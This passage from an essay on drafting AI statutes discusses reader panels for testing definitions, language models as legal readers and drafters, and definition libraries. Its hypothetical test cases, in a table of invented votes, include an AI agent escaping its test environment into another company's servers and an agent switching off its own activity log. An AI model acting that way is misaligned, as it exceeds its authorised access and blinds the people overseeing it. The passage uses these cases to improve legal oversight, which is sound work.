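The next step is to measure whether independent readers agree. Suppose a committee wants to compare the FRONTIER Act's phrase "loss of control of such model" with a replacement, "the model acts on a computer system that its operator has not authorised it to use". It writes 20 cases and records the answer it wants for each. It then recruits 24 people who took no part in the drafting, splits them into two groups of four engineers, four lawyers and four compliance officers, and gives each group one of the wordings. Each reader decides whether the developer must report each case and underlines the words they relied on. The numbers below are invented and cover four of the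 cases.

| Case | Answer the committee wants | Votes to report, original wording | Votes to report, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers | Report | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| An agent deletes the wrong files on a server it may use | No report | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| An agent switches off its own activity log on a server it may use | Report | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
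| An agent reads a public website that nobody told it to visit | No report | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two readers picked at random from the same panel gave different answers. If k of the 12 readers vote to report, that chance is 2k(12 − k)/(12 × 11). An 8–4 split gives 48%, and a unanimous panel gives zero. Average disagreement across the four cases falls from 36% with the original wording to 22% with the replacement.

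The replacement is clearer but worse, and a committee that measured only agreement would have wrongly adopted it. The majority gives the committee's answer in all four cases with the original wording but in only two with the replacement, because the new words exclude an agent that disables its own monitoring and may include one that reads a public page.

The drafter could add interference with monitoring to the definition and exclude publicly available material, then test again. The second round needs new readers and some new cases, since a drafter can fit the wording to the old ones.

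The pattern of votes also helps identify the fault. If the engineers agree on one answer and the lawyers agree on another, the phrase is probably ambiguous. If each group is divided, it is more likely to be vague.

At six minutes a case, the round takes 48 hours of readers' time, which costs much less than one lawsuit. But panels this small detect only large differences. Even if readers in general were evenly divided on a case, a panel of 12 would split 8–4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time.

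### Language models as readers and drafters

Language models can run a rougher version of this test on thousands of cases. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Henderson and colleagues (2025) built such a test for the written principles meant to guide AI systems' behaviour. A panel of models applied the principles to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Revising the rules on which the models disagreed made their judgements significantly more consistent, as did instructing them how to interpret a rule, much as legal canons do for judges.

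Those rules were not statutes, and agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because models trained on similar text may share a reading that no judge would adopt. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that models changed their legal interpretations when the question was rephrased, and that their answers matched people's only weakly to moderately. Newer models may be steadier. A committee can test how closely several models match its human panel by giving them all the same 20 cases. If the answers are close, the committee can use the models to search a larger bank of cases for weak points in the definition, and have people review the doubtful cases.

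Models already help with ordinary proofreading. The Canary Institute's analyst used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to go through the 269-page June draft in about a week. A model can trace every defined term and cross-reference in minutes.

Using a model to draft a clause is riskier than using it to check one, because a model asked for a clause will usually produce a complete one. If the instructions don't say who must run a test, the draft may name the developer, and the committee may not notice that this is a policy decision. Parliamentary Counsel would ask the committee who should run the test. A committee can partly reproduce this by telling the model to list every choice the instructions leave open before it starts drafting.

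Legislators can also approve fluent text without much scrutiny, so their approval does not show that it is well drafted. In 2023 the 36 councillors of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously approved an ordinance on stolen water meters and learned only afterwards that one of them had used ChatGPT to write it.

Using an AI model to draft rules for AI companies also raises a conflict of interest. Bullock guessed that Claude had helped to write Anthropic's draft bill, which would regulate Anthropic. Nobody has shown that a model favours its maker when drafting, but a legislature that uses one company's model could have a person and a competitor's model check the draft for exemptions that benefit the first company.

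### Libraries of definitions

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, reports that legislative staff often reuse a definition wholesale, even when the new law has a different goal. The handbook sorts legal definitions of AI into four families. Each entry sets a definition's wording beside its predecessor's and explains why it was written, which related terms limit its scope, and how courts, companies and legislators have received it.

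A 2018 defence law defines AI in five alternative ways, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The definition helped a large department plan, budget and assign responsibility, and its breadth did little harm there. If a statute with penalties used the same words, it would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

Checking a borrowed term against its source can also reveal a missing definition. The FRONTIER Act defines "artificial intelligence model" by reference to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which, as passed, defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence model". The omission matters because the bill defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, and a foundation model as a kind of artificial intelligence model. A court would probably find a sensible meaning, but a drafter who checked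 the source could add a one-sentence definition.

Cavello and colleagues offer no single correct definition, and their handbook closes with a chapter on when not to define AI at all. That restraint is sensible, because a library of definitions can spread mistakes as easily as good wording. New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its failure to cover cyberattacks that people direct. A library would protect drafters better if each entry also recorded the cases used to test the wording, how the readers voted and any later court rulings.

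### Objections to joint drafting

Engineers have reason to fear that lawyers' edits for clarity will change what a definition measures. Suppose a committee writes that a developer must act if a model produces "a statistically significant improvement" in novices' success at a laboratory task. A lawyer who finds this obscure might change it to "any improvement". The new rule is easy to read and enforce. But if the model gives no help at all, and 20% of people succeed with or without it, a trial with 50 people in each group will still show some improvement about 45% of the time. The drafting group can guard against this by having an engineer recalculate the error rates after every legal edit, and by requiring an engineer's approval for any edit to a test or threshold.

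A political objection is that legislators may not want clarity. Gluck and Bressman's respondents named the need for agreement as one source of ambiguity in statutes. The June draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development came out of months of negotiation between a Republican who wanted to override state laws and a Democrat who had favoured more oversight. If a reader panel had shown exactly which state laws the ban would override, one side might have abandoned the negotiations.

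Unclear wording avoided conflict only briefly in that case. Bullock thought that many opponents, including much of the AI safety community, would have dropped their opposition if the sponsors had shown that the clause removed only state frontier safety laws. The July bill narrowed the override to three subjects. Some compromises depend on leaving a question open, and the drafter can then specify who will answer it. A statute can assign the decision to an agency and limit the agency's discretion with a purpose clause. Arnold and Bernardo suggest, for instance, telling a regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. This preserves the compromise without leaving the meaning unsettled until a company faces a penalty.

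There is little direct evidence for embedded drafting. No published study appears to have isolated its effect on AI rules, and neither the surveys of drafting offices nor the experiments on legalese tested it. The case for embedding rests on the kinds of error found in existing texts and on reasoning about who could have noticed them.

A standards body could fairly compare embedded legal drafters with legal review at the end, without waiting for litigation. It might randomly assign half of 40 planned requirements to groups with an embedded drafter and the rest to groups with end review, and record the hours each group worked. Enforcement lawyers and engineers who did not know which group had written a clause would then apply it to the same set of cases. The body would score whether these readers agreed with each other, whether their answers matched the group's written intention, and whether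 they could name the evidence that would prove a breach. If the embedded groups did no better, the extra lawyer-days would be better used on reader panels.
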